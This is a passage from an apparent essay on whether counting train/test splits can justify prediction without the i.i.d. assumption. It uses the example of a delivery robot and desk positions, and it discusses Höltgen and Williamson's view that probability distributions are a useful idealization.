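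Predicting the future from a count of splits still requires an assumption. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 buildings with the desk at the end of the corridor and 10,000 with the desk halfway along it. Nearly every split puts plenty of both kinds in each part, and a robot trained on such a mixture would learn the difference. The delivery robot faces one of the rare exceptions, in which all the halfway desks are in the future. The theorem is correct about how rare this split is, but people do not move desks at random. Treating all splits as equally likely would bring back most of the i.i.d. assumption.

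Höltgen and Williamson accept that distributions can be a useful idealization in stable settings such as games of chance, and their objections mainly concern predicting human behaviour. Office furniture falls somewhere between these two cases. If no true distribution of office buildings exists, whether a halfway desk is out of distribution depends on which buildings and years someone decides to count.
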